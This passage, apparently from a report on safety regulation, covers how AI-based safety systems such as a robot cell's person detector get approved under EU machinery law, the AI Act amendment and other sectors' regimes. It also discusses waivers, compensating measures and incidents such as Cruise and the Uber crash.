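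The manager's signature should approve a specific system under specific conditions. For the robot cell, it might allow one version of the model to run with the laser scanner on and castings up to a stated weight. The form would list any objections and the remaining risks, such as a person falling towards the arm faster than the scanner's safety distance allows for. It should also name the person who can stop the cell at any hour without asking permission.

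## When an outside body must approve

The law may require someone outside the company to approve the robot cell before it starts, even if the plant manager is willing to start it. There are three legal models.

Under the lightest model of regulation, the maker checks its own product, signs a declaration that it complies with the law and starts selling it. The authorities may inspect it later. A stricter model requires an independent body to examine and certify the product before it is sold. Under the strictest model, each operator needs a regulator's permission before starting, as with a nuclear power station. A certificate covers the product wherever the maker sells it, whereas a permission usually covers one operator in one place, and the regulator can attach conditions to it or withdraw it.

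### Machinery in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation uses the first two models. From 20 January 2027, the procedure depends on whether a machine's category is listed in Annex I of the regulation.

| Group | Examples | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | Vehicle servicing lifts; certain AI safety systems | Always a notified body |
| Annex I, Part B | Protective devices that detect people, such as light curtains | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
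| Not listed | Most robot cells | The maker |

A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. Harmonised standards are European standards with a special legal status. Authorities presume that a product built to them meets the requirements they cover.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists the six categories in Part A, two of which concern AI. The first covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The second covers machinery with such a system built in, if nobody has sold the system separately. In that case, the notified body assesses only the AI system, so it would examine how the detector stops the arm but not whether the gripper can hold a casting.

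The manufacturer can choose between three procedures:

- In a type-examination, the notified body examines the design and certifies it. The manufacturer then makes sure that every unit matches. This suits a developer that sells hundreds of identical detectors.
- In unit verification, the body examines one particular machine, which suits an integrator that builds a single cell.
- Under full quality assurance, the body approves and monitors the company's system for designing, building and testing its products. This suits a large maker with many models, but the result depends more on the maker's own tests.

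After any of these, the body's identification number appears next to the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product complies with EU law. If there is no number, a buyer knows that the manufacturer assessed the machine without an outside body.

Notified bodies and their assessors may not design, sell, own or maintain the machines they assess, or advise on them as consultants. The assessors' pay may not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. These rules are stricter than the arrangement at Boeing, where company employees acted for the regulator. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, so a strict body may lose business to a lenient one.

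The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) make clear that an integrator does not need a new certificate just for building a separately sold, already certified detector into a cell. This avoids paying twice for the same assessment. However, the certifying body may not have tested the detector in the conditions at a particular factory, such as evening sun on a wet floor, so the integrator has to cover those conditions in its own risk assessment.

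The new rules have no transition period, according to *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* (Launer and Karrasch, 2026), a presentation by two lawyers. A cell handed over on 21 January 2027 must comply even if the builder designed it in 2025. Certificates issued under the old Machinery Directive remain valid until they expire. A product that must also meet new AI requirements can get a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

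It is less clear what evidence a notified body should accept. DGUV Forum (2025), a German journal on workplace safety, reports that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe. A notified body would therefore have to decide whether to certify the detector on incomplete evidence, and the doubts about assessors' skills apply to notified bodies too.

AI safety systems may not stay in Part A permanently. The Commission can put a category there if it presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. AI safety systems currently meet both of these further conditions. If good standards appear and risk assessment methods mature, the Commission could move these systems to Part B, and makers that follow the standards could then assess their own systems.

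### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The robot cell's developer trains the detector and then freezes it, so that it gives the same answers until someone installs a new version. Lawyers and testing companies disagree about whether such a model belongs in Part A.

Balaire (2025), in *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems*, argues that pre-trained models are covered because their behaviour evolved during training and is hard to predict, whether or not they continue to learn. Balaire works for Intertek, which sells conformity assessments and would gain customers if this view prevailed. Intertek's short summary, *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, concludes only that pre-trained models "may" be covered.

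Launer and Karrasch, by contrast, hold that a fully trained system that no longer develops is outside the category. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" supports them, since a frozen detector does not change by itself. The history of the law also supports them, because the Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered all software that performs safety functions, including AI, and the final text is much narrower.

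The recitals support both sides. One excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen detector can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rule for recognising people. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, notes that many gradations are possible between such software and systems that learn freely. Another recital explains that self-evolving systems need outside assessment because they depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. Dependence on data and opacity apply to a frozen network as much as to one that keeps learning.

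TR 5469 already requires a model in a safety function to finish learning before it enters service. If Part A covered only models that learn in use, as the narrow reading holds, it would apply almost entirely to systems that careful engineers would not build. The broad reading is therefore more sensible as safety policy, though the narrow one fits the wording better.

How much the dispute matters depends on how the detector reaches the factory.

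| Reading | Developer sells the detector as a safety component | Integrator develops it and builds it into the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen models are covered | Notified body | Notified body, for the AI system only |
| Frozen models are not covered | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant | Integrator's own declaration |

A detector sold separately would still be in Part B because it detects people. Its maker could assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. Participants at the European Commission's April 2026 meeting were concerned that existing standards only partly covered AI. Under either reading, that detector currently needs assessment by a notified body. An integrator that develops its own detector would benefit most from the narrow reading, although its workers face the same danger.

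The official guide's coverage of AI is unfinished, and the guide is unlikely to settle the matter because the European Commission has confirmed that it will not be binding. A court could therefore reach a different conclusion. Until a court rules, an integrator that relies on the narrow reading risks having to withdraw a cell it has already sold. Using a notified body avoids that risk but costs money and takes time.

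### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The same dispute affects the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs third-party assessment. If a frozen detector does not need a notified body under machinery law, it is not high-risk under this rule.

The Act originally applied to high-risk AI in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Under it, most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among other things. These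 requirements must also reflect the Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including safety components in the operation of gas, water and electricity supply |
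| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as lifts |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

For more than 18 months, notified bodies will assess AI safety systems under the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, before the detailed AI requirements apply. Launer and Karrasch list several general requirements for self-evolving systems, which must stay within their defined range of movement, may not shift the limits of their safety functions and must record data on safety decisions. Until machinery has its own standards, makers may also use those written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers who analysed the provisional text, advise makers to base their risk assessments on the current state of science and technology if no such standards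 exist yet.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, quality control or similar non-safety purposes does not count, but an AI system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. The definition clearly covers the detector and excludes a program that counts pallets. A program that runs a reactor hotter to save time is harder to classify. Its purpose is efficiency, but its failure could cause an explosion if the conventional trip also failed, and the definition does not specify whether to take the trip into account.

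The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) gave practical examples in May, before the definition changed, so makers should not rely on them for borderline cases.

The main argument for the amendment is that makers would otherwise have had to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same machine. The law firm Cooley adds that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the AI Act requires. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

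The machinery change was the more disputed part. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the change as presented at short notice and contentious for a long time. One objection is that duties that protect workers, such as monitoring after sale, will apply up to a year later. Another is that the Commission will write the new requirements itself. Parliament or the national governments can block its text within two months, but they can't amend it.

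A more serious objection concerns the competence of assessment bodies. Under the AI Act, these bodies must state which kinds of AI they are qualified to assess, using codes that include one for systems that process images and video. The amendment removed machinery from the products these codes cover. A notified body for machinery must still have staff with suitable technical knowledge, but it can assess the robot cell's detector without the image-processing code. One set of rules for one machine is a sensible aim, but the Commission and national authorities should apply an equally specific test of competence to machinery bodies.

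Outside machinery, even high-risk AI does not always need a certificate. Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI safety component for a gas network can normally assess its own system, although a failure there could hurt far more people than the failure of one robot arm.

### Nuclear power, aviation, rail, shipping and US workplaces

The Machinery Regulation excludes aircraft, trains, seagoing ships and most road vehicles. It also excludes nuclear equipment if applying the regulation could undermine nuclear safety. These industries have their own approval systems.

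**Nuclear power.** In Britain, a nuclear site needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the operator must support important changes with a safety case, which ONR can examine before allowing the work. If an AI system kept learning in service, the operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe. Adelard considers this "likely to be infeasible in most cases" and mostly assumes that models stop learning before they enter service. In September 2024, ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published joint considerations for AI, which are not an approval of any system. By the end of 2025, neither ONR nor the US regulator had announced approval of a trained model for a reactor's protection system. Working plants have used AI for lesser tasks, such as searching technical documents at the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

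**Aviation.** EASA in Europe and the FAA in the United States certify an aircraft's design before it can enter ordinary service. The maker agrees with the regulator which requirements apply, then supplies analyses, ground tests and flight tests for each. The European Union's 2026 amendment leaves this system in place, but the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which uses conventional algorithms to land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. Daedalean and Avidyne sought approval for a camera system that uses a neural network to spot other aircraft, but had not announced approval by the end of 2025.

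**Rail.** The EU Agency for Railways authorises trains that run in more than one member state, while national authorities can authorise those that stay in one country. Applicants provide certificates of compliance with technical specifications and, for significant changes, an independent body's report on their risk assessment. Regulators have accepted driverless trains for decades, but mostly on closed metro lines with conventional control systems. The largest example outside cities is AutoHaul, which runs Rio Tinto's iron ore trains through Western Australia without drivers. The Australian rail regulator approved it in 2018, but this provides little evidence about whether a regulator would accept trained models in safety functions.

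**Shipping.** The country where a ship is registered approves it, usually with the help of a classification society such as DNV or Bureau Veritas. For an unusual design, the owner generally has to show that the ship is at least as safe as a conventional one. The *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian container ship designed to sail without a crew, began commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board while its owner tested the automation. The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. Until the mandatory code takes effect, approval depends largely on each country's judgement.

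In the United States, no federal agency approves an ordinary robot cell before it starts. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to guard machines and protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but its inspectors often arrive only after a complaint or an accident. In 1988, however, OSHA allowed certain metal presses to start automatically once a sensor detected that the worker's hands were clear, provided that a third party recognised by OSHA had validated the system. No organisation obtained that recognition, so employers could not use the method. Europe could have a similar problem on a smaller scale if too few notified bodies are willing to assess machine learning.

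### Permits for driverless vehicles

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Permission to drive without a person at the wheel comes mainly from the states, which differ greatly in the evidence they require.

California gives permission for self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Applicants describe where and in what conditions the vehicle can drive, certify that they have tested it there, and provide a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. The DMV relies mainly on this information and does not test the car's driving itself. Waymo has permission to run a paid driverless taxi service. Since July 2026, police have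 been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

The DMV's 2025 proposal for stricter rules included a minimum of 50,000 test miles before a light vehicle could move to the next stage. Completing that distance without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 16,700 miles. The test would reveal common faults but provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes, which are thousands of times rarer than that among human drivers.

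Texas requires much less. Companies such as Aurora started there without a specific state permit. Since May 2026, under a 2025 law, commercial driverless operators have needed authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department. This prior permission is close to the maker's own declaration, because the company itself states that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop if the system fails. The company also gives emergency services a plan for handling the vehicles. The state can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

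The UK is introducing a more demanding system under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and the Act calls for safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme for passenger services to spring 2026 so that pilots could begin earlier. Taxi-like services under the scheme also need consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

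### The suspension of Cruise

In all three places, the regulator depends on the company for much of its information. California learned how serious this can be from its experience with Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mainly by General Motors. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath. The safe state here was to stay still, although pulling over is sensible after many collisions.

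Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the complete recording ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play it but had trouble with the internet connection, and that they did not describe the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting.

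On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise later corrected the software fault behind the safety finding through a recall. The misrepresentation cast doubt on everything else the company had submitted, because officials could no longer assume that its reports disclosed every problem.

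In 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay $1.5 million because its crash reports to the US road safety agency had left out the dragging. It later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

British law makes it a crime for companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. These penalties deter companies only if regulators have a good chance of discovering what is missing. Regulators could require companies to hand over complete recordings and logs within a fixed time after every serious event, and compare them with police and hospital records.

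A notified body assessing the robot cell may certify an unsafe detector if the developer leaves out the results for crouching workers. The body should ask for the raw test results, including failed tests and abandoned versions, and choose some of the test films itself.

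## Going live before validation is complete

Plants often want to start an AI system before every test is finished. IEC 61511 requires engineers to complete the validation of a safety system before the hazard is present. The assessor who checks their work can recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, and qualified acceptance lets a system start while some conditions are outstanding. This is compatible with the validation requirement as long as nobody depends on the unfinished part for protection.

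### The three verdicts

Before the hazard is present, the assessor must confirm that the team has resolved every difference between the system and its safety requirements specification. The team can resolve a difference by completing a missing test, switching off the untested feature, or changing the specification so that another device does the job and then validating that device in full.

An assessor would reach a different verdict on each of three versions of the robot cell. In the first, a laser scanner stops the arm when anyone enters, the engineers have finished testing the scanner, and the detector stays off. The assessor can recommend acceptance. In the second, the detector also slows the arm when someone approaches, but the engineers have not finished testing it on crouching workers. The assessor can recommend qualified acceptance if the detector cannot delay or override the scanner,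 the factory does not claim that the detector protects anyone, and the engineers finish the tests within three months. In the third, only the detector protects the opening and the same tests are missing, so the assessor should recommend rejection.

Conventional safety systems also have temporary gaps, for example while a technician repairs a sensor. The 61508 Association suggests that assessors ask whether the system shuts the process down if a fault lasts longer than the permitted repair time, and what else protects people while the system is out of action for a routine test. A gap in the evidence for an AI system also needs other protection and a deadline. The deadline is harder to set for an AI system. A technician knows roughly how long it takes to replace a sensor, but nobody knows how long it will take to make a detector recognise crouching workers, or whether more training will achieve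 it.

### Open items and waivers

Process plants commonly sort punch-list items into those that staff must close before start-up and those that can wait. For each item, engineers can assume the worst plausible result and ask whether anyone could get hurt. If so, staff must close the item before start-up. The table applies this test to the version of the robot cell with a scanner.

| Open item | When to close it | Reason |
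|---|---|---|
| Nobody has timed the scanner's stop with the heaviest casting | Before start-up | The arm may stop too late |
| Nobody has checked that the detector cannot delay the scanner's signal | Before start-up | The detector could defeat the only proven protection |
| The person at the reset button cannot see the whole cell | Before start-up | The arm could restart beside a hidden worker |
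| The detector's tests on crouching workers are unfinished | After start-up | The scanner stops the arm for them |
| The detector slows the arm too often | After start-up | The factory loses production, but nobody is in danger |
| The spare camera has not arrived | After start-up | The cell can run without the detector |

Someone should also review the list as a whole, because minor items can combine. A broken lamp and an unwritten schedule for cleaning the camera may each seem harmless but together could leave the detector with pictures too dark to use. A team that is late will be tempted to move items into the second group, so each move needs a written reason.

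If the plant starts while the system still falls short of a safety requirement, it needs a waiver, a temporary written permission from a manager with the authority to accept the risk. A waiver for the detector might contain the following:

| Part of the waiver | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The engineering manager, by name |
| Reason | The developer is still collecting films of crouching workers on the late shift |
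| Compensating measure | The scanner stops the arm at every entry, and the factory claims no protection from the detector |
| Expiry date | Three months after start-up, when the controller switches the detector off |
| Trigger for withdrawal | Any entry the scanner misses, any bypass of the scanner, or four entries the detector misses |

A named owner matters because nobody is responsible for a task assigned to "the project team" once the project ends. The controller should enforce the expiry date itself, since staff in a busy factory can easily forget it.

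The engineers can calculate a sensible trigger for the detector. Suppose people enter a quieter cell 500 times a year, or 125 times in three months, and tests suggest that the detector misses one entry in 100. It should then miss about one entry during the waiver. If the tests are right, there is only about a 4 per cent chance of four or more misses, so that many would be good evidence that the detector is worse than the tests suggested. A single miss by the scanner is enough to stop the cell, because the waiver relies on the scanner.

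### Advisory operation, narrower limits and lower speed

Another way to start early is to limit the AI's authority. In advisory operation, it shows its output to a person who decides whether to act, whereas in shadow operation nobody uses the output. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the example of a model that predicts when equipment needs maintenance and can read the plant's data but not change anything. A statistical check flags unusual predictions, and a log records the model's inputs and outputs. The agencies prefer the plant to send data out to the model, so that an attacker who takes over the model has no permanent route into the control network. Staff can then put the model's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

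Advisory operation suits slow decisions. If a program recommends running a reactor two degrees hotter, an operator has time to check the pressure and ask a colleague. Advisory operation does not suit the robot cell, because nobody could read a warning and stop the arm within a second.

It also protects people only if operators check the advice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI misses. They recommend training staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. A plant can measure how well these checks work by including 20 deliberately bad recommendations in a simulator session. If the operators accept four of them, one in five gets through, and the plant can claim at most a fivefold reduction in risk from their checks.

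The engineers can also validate the system for a narrower set of conditions. They might run the robot cell only in daylight and only with light castings, and add other conditions as they finish testing them. Each limit needs something to enforce it. A light sensor can stop the arm at dusk, but a rule that everyone must wear a yellow vest depends on people remembering, and the detector may be least reliable at detecting those who forget.

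Slowing the arm gives the detector more time. An arm moving at 2 metres a second takes 0.4 seconds to brake, but at half that speed it takes 0.2, so the detector gets 12 pictures instead of 10. If it misses a crouching worker in a quarter of pictures and its errors are independent, the chance of missing the worker every time falls from one in a million to one in 17 million. But if it never recognises one in five crouching poses, the extra pictures don't help workers in those poses. The lower speed still helps them a little, because a casting at half speed has a quarter of the energy, although it could still easily crush a hand.

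These measures are easy to undo. A supervisor might raise the speed to catch up on orders, or let visitors in through the opening. The 61508 Association lists higher speed and more people near the equipment among seemingly simple changes that can alter how much protection a plant needs. Staff should therefore treat such changes as safety changes, even if the cell runs well afterwards.

### Waymo's four controls

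Waymo's Safety Board can limit a release as well as approve or reject it. Favarò and colleagues describe four controls, which the table applies to robot cells.

| Control | How Waymo uses it | Equivalent for robot cells |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in scope | Leaves out conditions in which it has less confidence, such as denser fog | Daylight and light castings only |
| Rollout pace | Introduces the release in phases across the fleet and in each area, following a plan set beforehand | One cell first, then three, then ten |
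| Total mileage | Caps the miles the fleet may drive | A cap on operating hours or entries |
| Distribution by city | Divides the miles among cities according to how well it understands each one | More hours at the factory whose light and dust the engineers have measured |

The same conditions are in scope in every city, but they occur more often in some cities than in others. For example, Waymo may allow a certain intensity of rain everywhere, yet one city may get much more of it or have less predictable weather. Dividing the miles among cities lets the company limit its exposure in that city without banning driving in the rain.

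During a phased rollout, extra monitoring shows whether the cars perform as the company predicted. This works well for common faults but provides little evidence about rare ones. Suppose a new detector has a fault that appears about once in 100 days in each cell. A company that starts ten cells together can expect three such events in the first 30 days, compared with 0.3 if it starts with one cell. That single cell has a 74 per cent chance of showing no fault in those 30 days, and the company may then install the faulty detector in the other nine.

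A mileage cap similarly limits the total harm, though it doesn't make any single mile safer. If a release might cause one serious crash per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes to at most 0.1.

Waymo also has a procedure for requirements that have not passed their tests. If the risk from one of them remains above "very low" after staff have tried to reduce it, it becomes an "Escalated Issue", which needs its own review and approval and has a target date for resolution. Narrowing the conditions in which the cars may drive also helps, because those conditions determine which requirements apply to the release. For example, if the cars may not drive in dense fog, a failed fog test no longer means that the release has an unmet requirement.

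This procedure is stricter than a list of open items because every significant gap gets its own decision. Its weakness is that small risks add up. If a factory had 200 open items and each added a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, together they would add about a one in 50 chance per year. Waymo's separate estimate of the overall collision rate should reflect some of this combined risk. A factory that copies the procedure also needs a limit on the total risk from its open items.

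### How much a second device helps

A separate guard can compensate for weak evidence about the AI, but only if the two do not fail together. In the quieter cell, suppose the engineers can show only that the detector misses no more than one entry in 100. With 500 entries a year, up to five people would meet a moving arm. Now suppose they add a scanner that fails on one entry in 1,000, independently of the detector. The expected number of unprotected entries falls to

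500 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.005 a year

or one in 200 years. If the factory also restricts access to 20 entries a year, the result is 0.0002, or one in 5,000 years. The next table shows what happens if the failures are not independent.

| Assumption | Unprotected entries a year, with 500 entries | Unprotected entries a year, with 20 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 5 | 0.2 |
| Detector and scanner fail independently | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
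| A tenth of scanner failures have a cause that also defeats the detector | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| All scanner failures have such a cause | 0.5 | 0.02 |

SIL 2 allows about 0.009 dangerous failures a year. With 500 entries, the cell meets this limit if the failures are independent, but reaches about six times the limit if only a tenth of the scanner's failures have a shared cause.

The camera and scanner in the robot cell have several obvious shared causes of failure. Dust can cover both, and a technician clearing a jam may bypass both. A worker might also climb onto the conveyor, above the scanner's beam and in a pose that few of the camera's training pictures show. Both devices rely on the same brakes, which the calculation leaves out.

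Tests can disprove independence more easily than prove it. If the devices are independent, both should fail on one entry in 100,000, so a single joint failure in 1,000 staged entries would be strong evidence against independence. No joint failures in 1,000 entries would show only that the joint failure rate is below about one in 330. The engineers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure in the design and in daily work, and stage entries that involve those causes.

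Restricting access can also help less than the calculation suggests. The 20 entries that remain are likely to be the ones nobody can avoid, such as clearing jams, when workers crouch. If the detector misses a quarter of crouching workers, the result is

20 × 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.005 a year

which is the same as with 500 ordinary entries. It would be safer to lock off the arm's power before anyone clears a jam, so that these entries depend on neither device.

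At 500 entries a year, the scanner in this example would fail every two years, which is too often for any SIL. A scanner that the engineers have validated to SIL 2 would meet the limit alone, so the factory would not have to argue about independence. This is the better choice for a waiver, because the detector's performance is in doubt.

### Human supervision and the Uber crash

The cheapest compensating measure is often a person who watches the AI and steps in when it makes a mistake. Uber relied on such a person when it tested self-driving cars in Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

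The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car was travelling at about 20 metres a second and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It could not classify anyone away from a crossing as a pedestrian.

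The software detected a likely collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the car did not warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

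The operator was watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. An alert driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard could have stopped in about 60 metres. Herzberg would have been harder to see in the dark, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one. It had cameras in its cars but rarely checked the recordings. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company criminally. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

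People find it hard to keep watching a system that nearly always works, and Uber had removed most of the other protection, so blaming its choice of operator would be too simple. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it used two operators, left Volvo's braking on and removed the delay.

A supervisor at the robot cell would face a harder task. If the detector misses five entries a year, the supervisor has to intervene about once every 73 days, and each time has about one second to notice the mistake and press the stop button. Even the usual tenfold credit for human action would be far too generous.

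People can protect the cell better if the equipment waits while they decide. The supervisor could keep a gate locked, stop the arm when someone asks to enter, and open the gate only once the arm is still. A distracted supervisor would then delay the work without endangering anyone. If the task requires constant watching, the company should limit shift lengths, review recordings and test whether supervisors react in time.

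### Legal routes to an early start

A company's internal waiver does not suspend the law, but the EU's AI Act has an exception for urgent cases. Under the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, a national authority can allow a particular high-risk AI system into use before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environmental protection or the protection of key industrial assets. The permission lasts for a limited period, and the assessment must continue without undue delay. The European Commission's *Recital 130* explains that rapid access to new technology can be crucial for health and safety.

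This exception does not cover machinery. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, only a few of the Act's articles still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and the article containing the exception is not one of them. The exception could cover an AI safety component in a gas or electricity network, but the Act's duties for those systems only begin in December 2027, so until then the Act requires no assessment that could be postponed.

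Machinery has its own, narrower emergency route. Under a 2024 amendment to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, authorities can allow "crisis-relevant goods" into use before a notified body has finished assessing them, during a declared emergency in the EU's internal market. A cell that stacks castings would be very unlikely to qualify.

Testing under real conditions is more promising. The AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but not tests in real-world conditions. The 2026 amendment, however, lets member states allow such tests for high-risk AI in machinery. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, the new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026.

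A factory can't use this route until its own country has adopted a framework and notified the Commission. It must then agree a test plan with the national authority. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* defines such a plan as covering the purpose, methods, place, people, duration and monitoring of the test. Most of the conditions come from the Act's general rules on testing:

- The test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of six months.
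- Qualified people must oversee it.
- Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw.
- After a serious incident, the provider must report it and reduce the danger at once, or suspend the test.

The general rules also require that people can reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. The machinery version omits this condition, perhaps because a blow from a robot arm cannot be reversed. Without it, physical protection during the test is more important. The test must be meant to check whether the AI meets the Act's requirements, so a factory could not use it in place of permission to run ordinary production. The route is open only to high-risk AI, and lawyers still disagree about whether a frozen detector counts as high-risk.

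The Machinery Regulation has two other exceptions, which are of little use to a working factory. It excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. It also lets makers show non-compliant machines at trade fairs if they display a visible sign stating the non-compliance and protect people during demonstrations. A maker could therefore demonstrate the robot cell at a fair but not use it to stack a customer's castings.

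"Partly completed machinery" is an assembly that cannot perform a specific job by itself and that someone will build into a machine, such as a robot arm without a gripper or a task. A complete cell with unfinished validation does not fit this definition and still counts as machinery. So does a cell that lacks only the software for its intended job, which means that an integrator cannot avoid its duties by delivering the cell first and the detector's model later.

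Other fields use temporary or experimental permits. In Europe, an aircraft that does not yet meet all the airworthiness requirements can get a permit to fly under stated conditions, normally for up to 12 months. American experimental certificates allow test flights but not carrying passengers or goods for payment, which removes much of the commercial reason to keep an aircraft experimental.

American workplace law has two comparable permissions. An employer that cannot meet a new standard in time can apply for a temporary variance, which lasts up to a year and can be renewed at most twice, for 180 days each time. The employer must show that it is taking all available steps to protect its workers. An experimental variance lets an employer take part in an approved trial of better ways to protect workers. A factory could make a good case for an experimental variance if its detector might prevent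 injuries, but a weaker one if it only saves 40 minutes of production a day.

### When a temporary permission becomes permanent

The usual objection to waivers is that they never end. Each month without an accident makes the missing test seem less important, and the people who understood the problem move to other jobs.

NASA's space shuttle is one example. In 1985, after hot gas burned through a seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center formally restricted further launches until the problem was dealt with, but its booster manager regularly waived the restriction. In January 1986, a seal in a different booster joint failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated found that no system required every level of management to consider such waivers.

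Supporters of waivers can reply that strict deadlines prevent this. The factory could allow one renewal and require a more senior manager to sign it. It could also limit total exposure. A cell with 0.005 unprotected entries a year would have 0.00125 during a three-month waiver but 0.025 over five years. A fixed allowance of entries or hours makes this accumulation easier to see than a series of short extensions does.

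The compensating measure also affects people's motives. If the scanner stops the arm for every pallet, the lost production gives managers a good reason to finish testing the detector, but it also gives workers a reason to bypass the scanner. If the measure doesn't disrupt production, managers have less reason to finish the tests, and nobody minds if the measure stays forever. Keeping it permanently is sometimes the right outcome. If the cell runs well with the scanner alone, the factory can remove the detector from the specification and close the waiver.

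An automatic deadline is the strongest of these remedies because it works even if everyone forgets about the waiver. However, it must leave the plant in a safe state. Switching off the detector at midnight is harmless if the scanner still works, but switching off a program that controls a furnace could create a new danger, so the plant should arrange a supervised change to conventional control before the permission expires.

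### Who carries the risk

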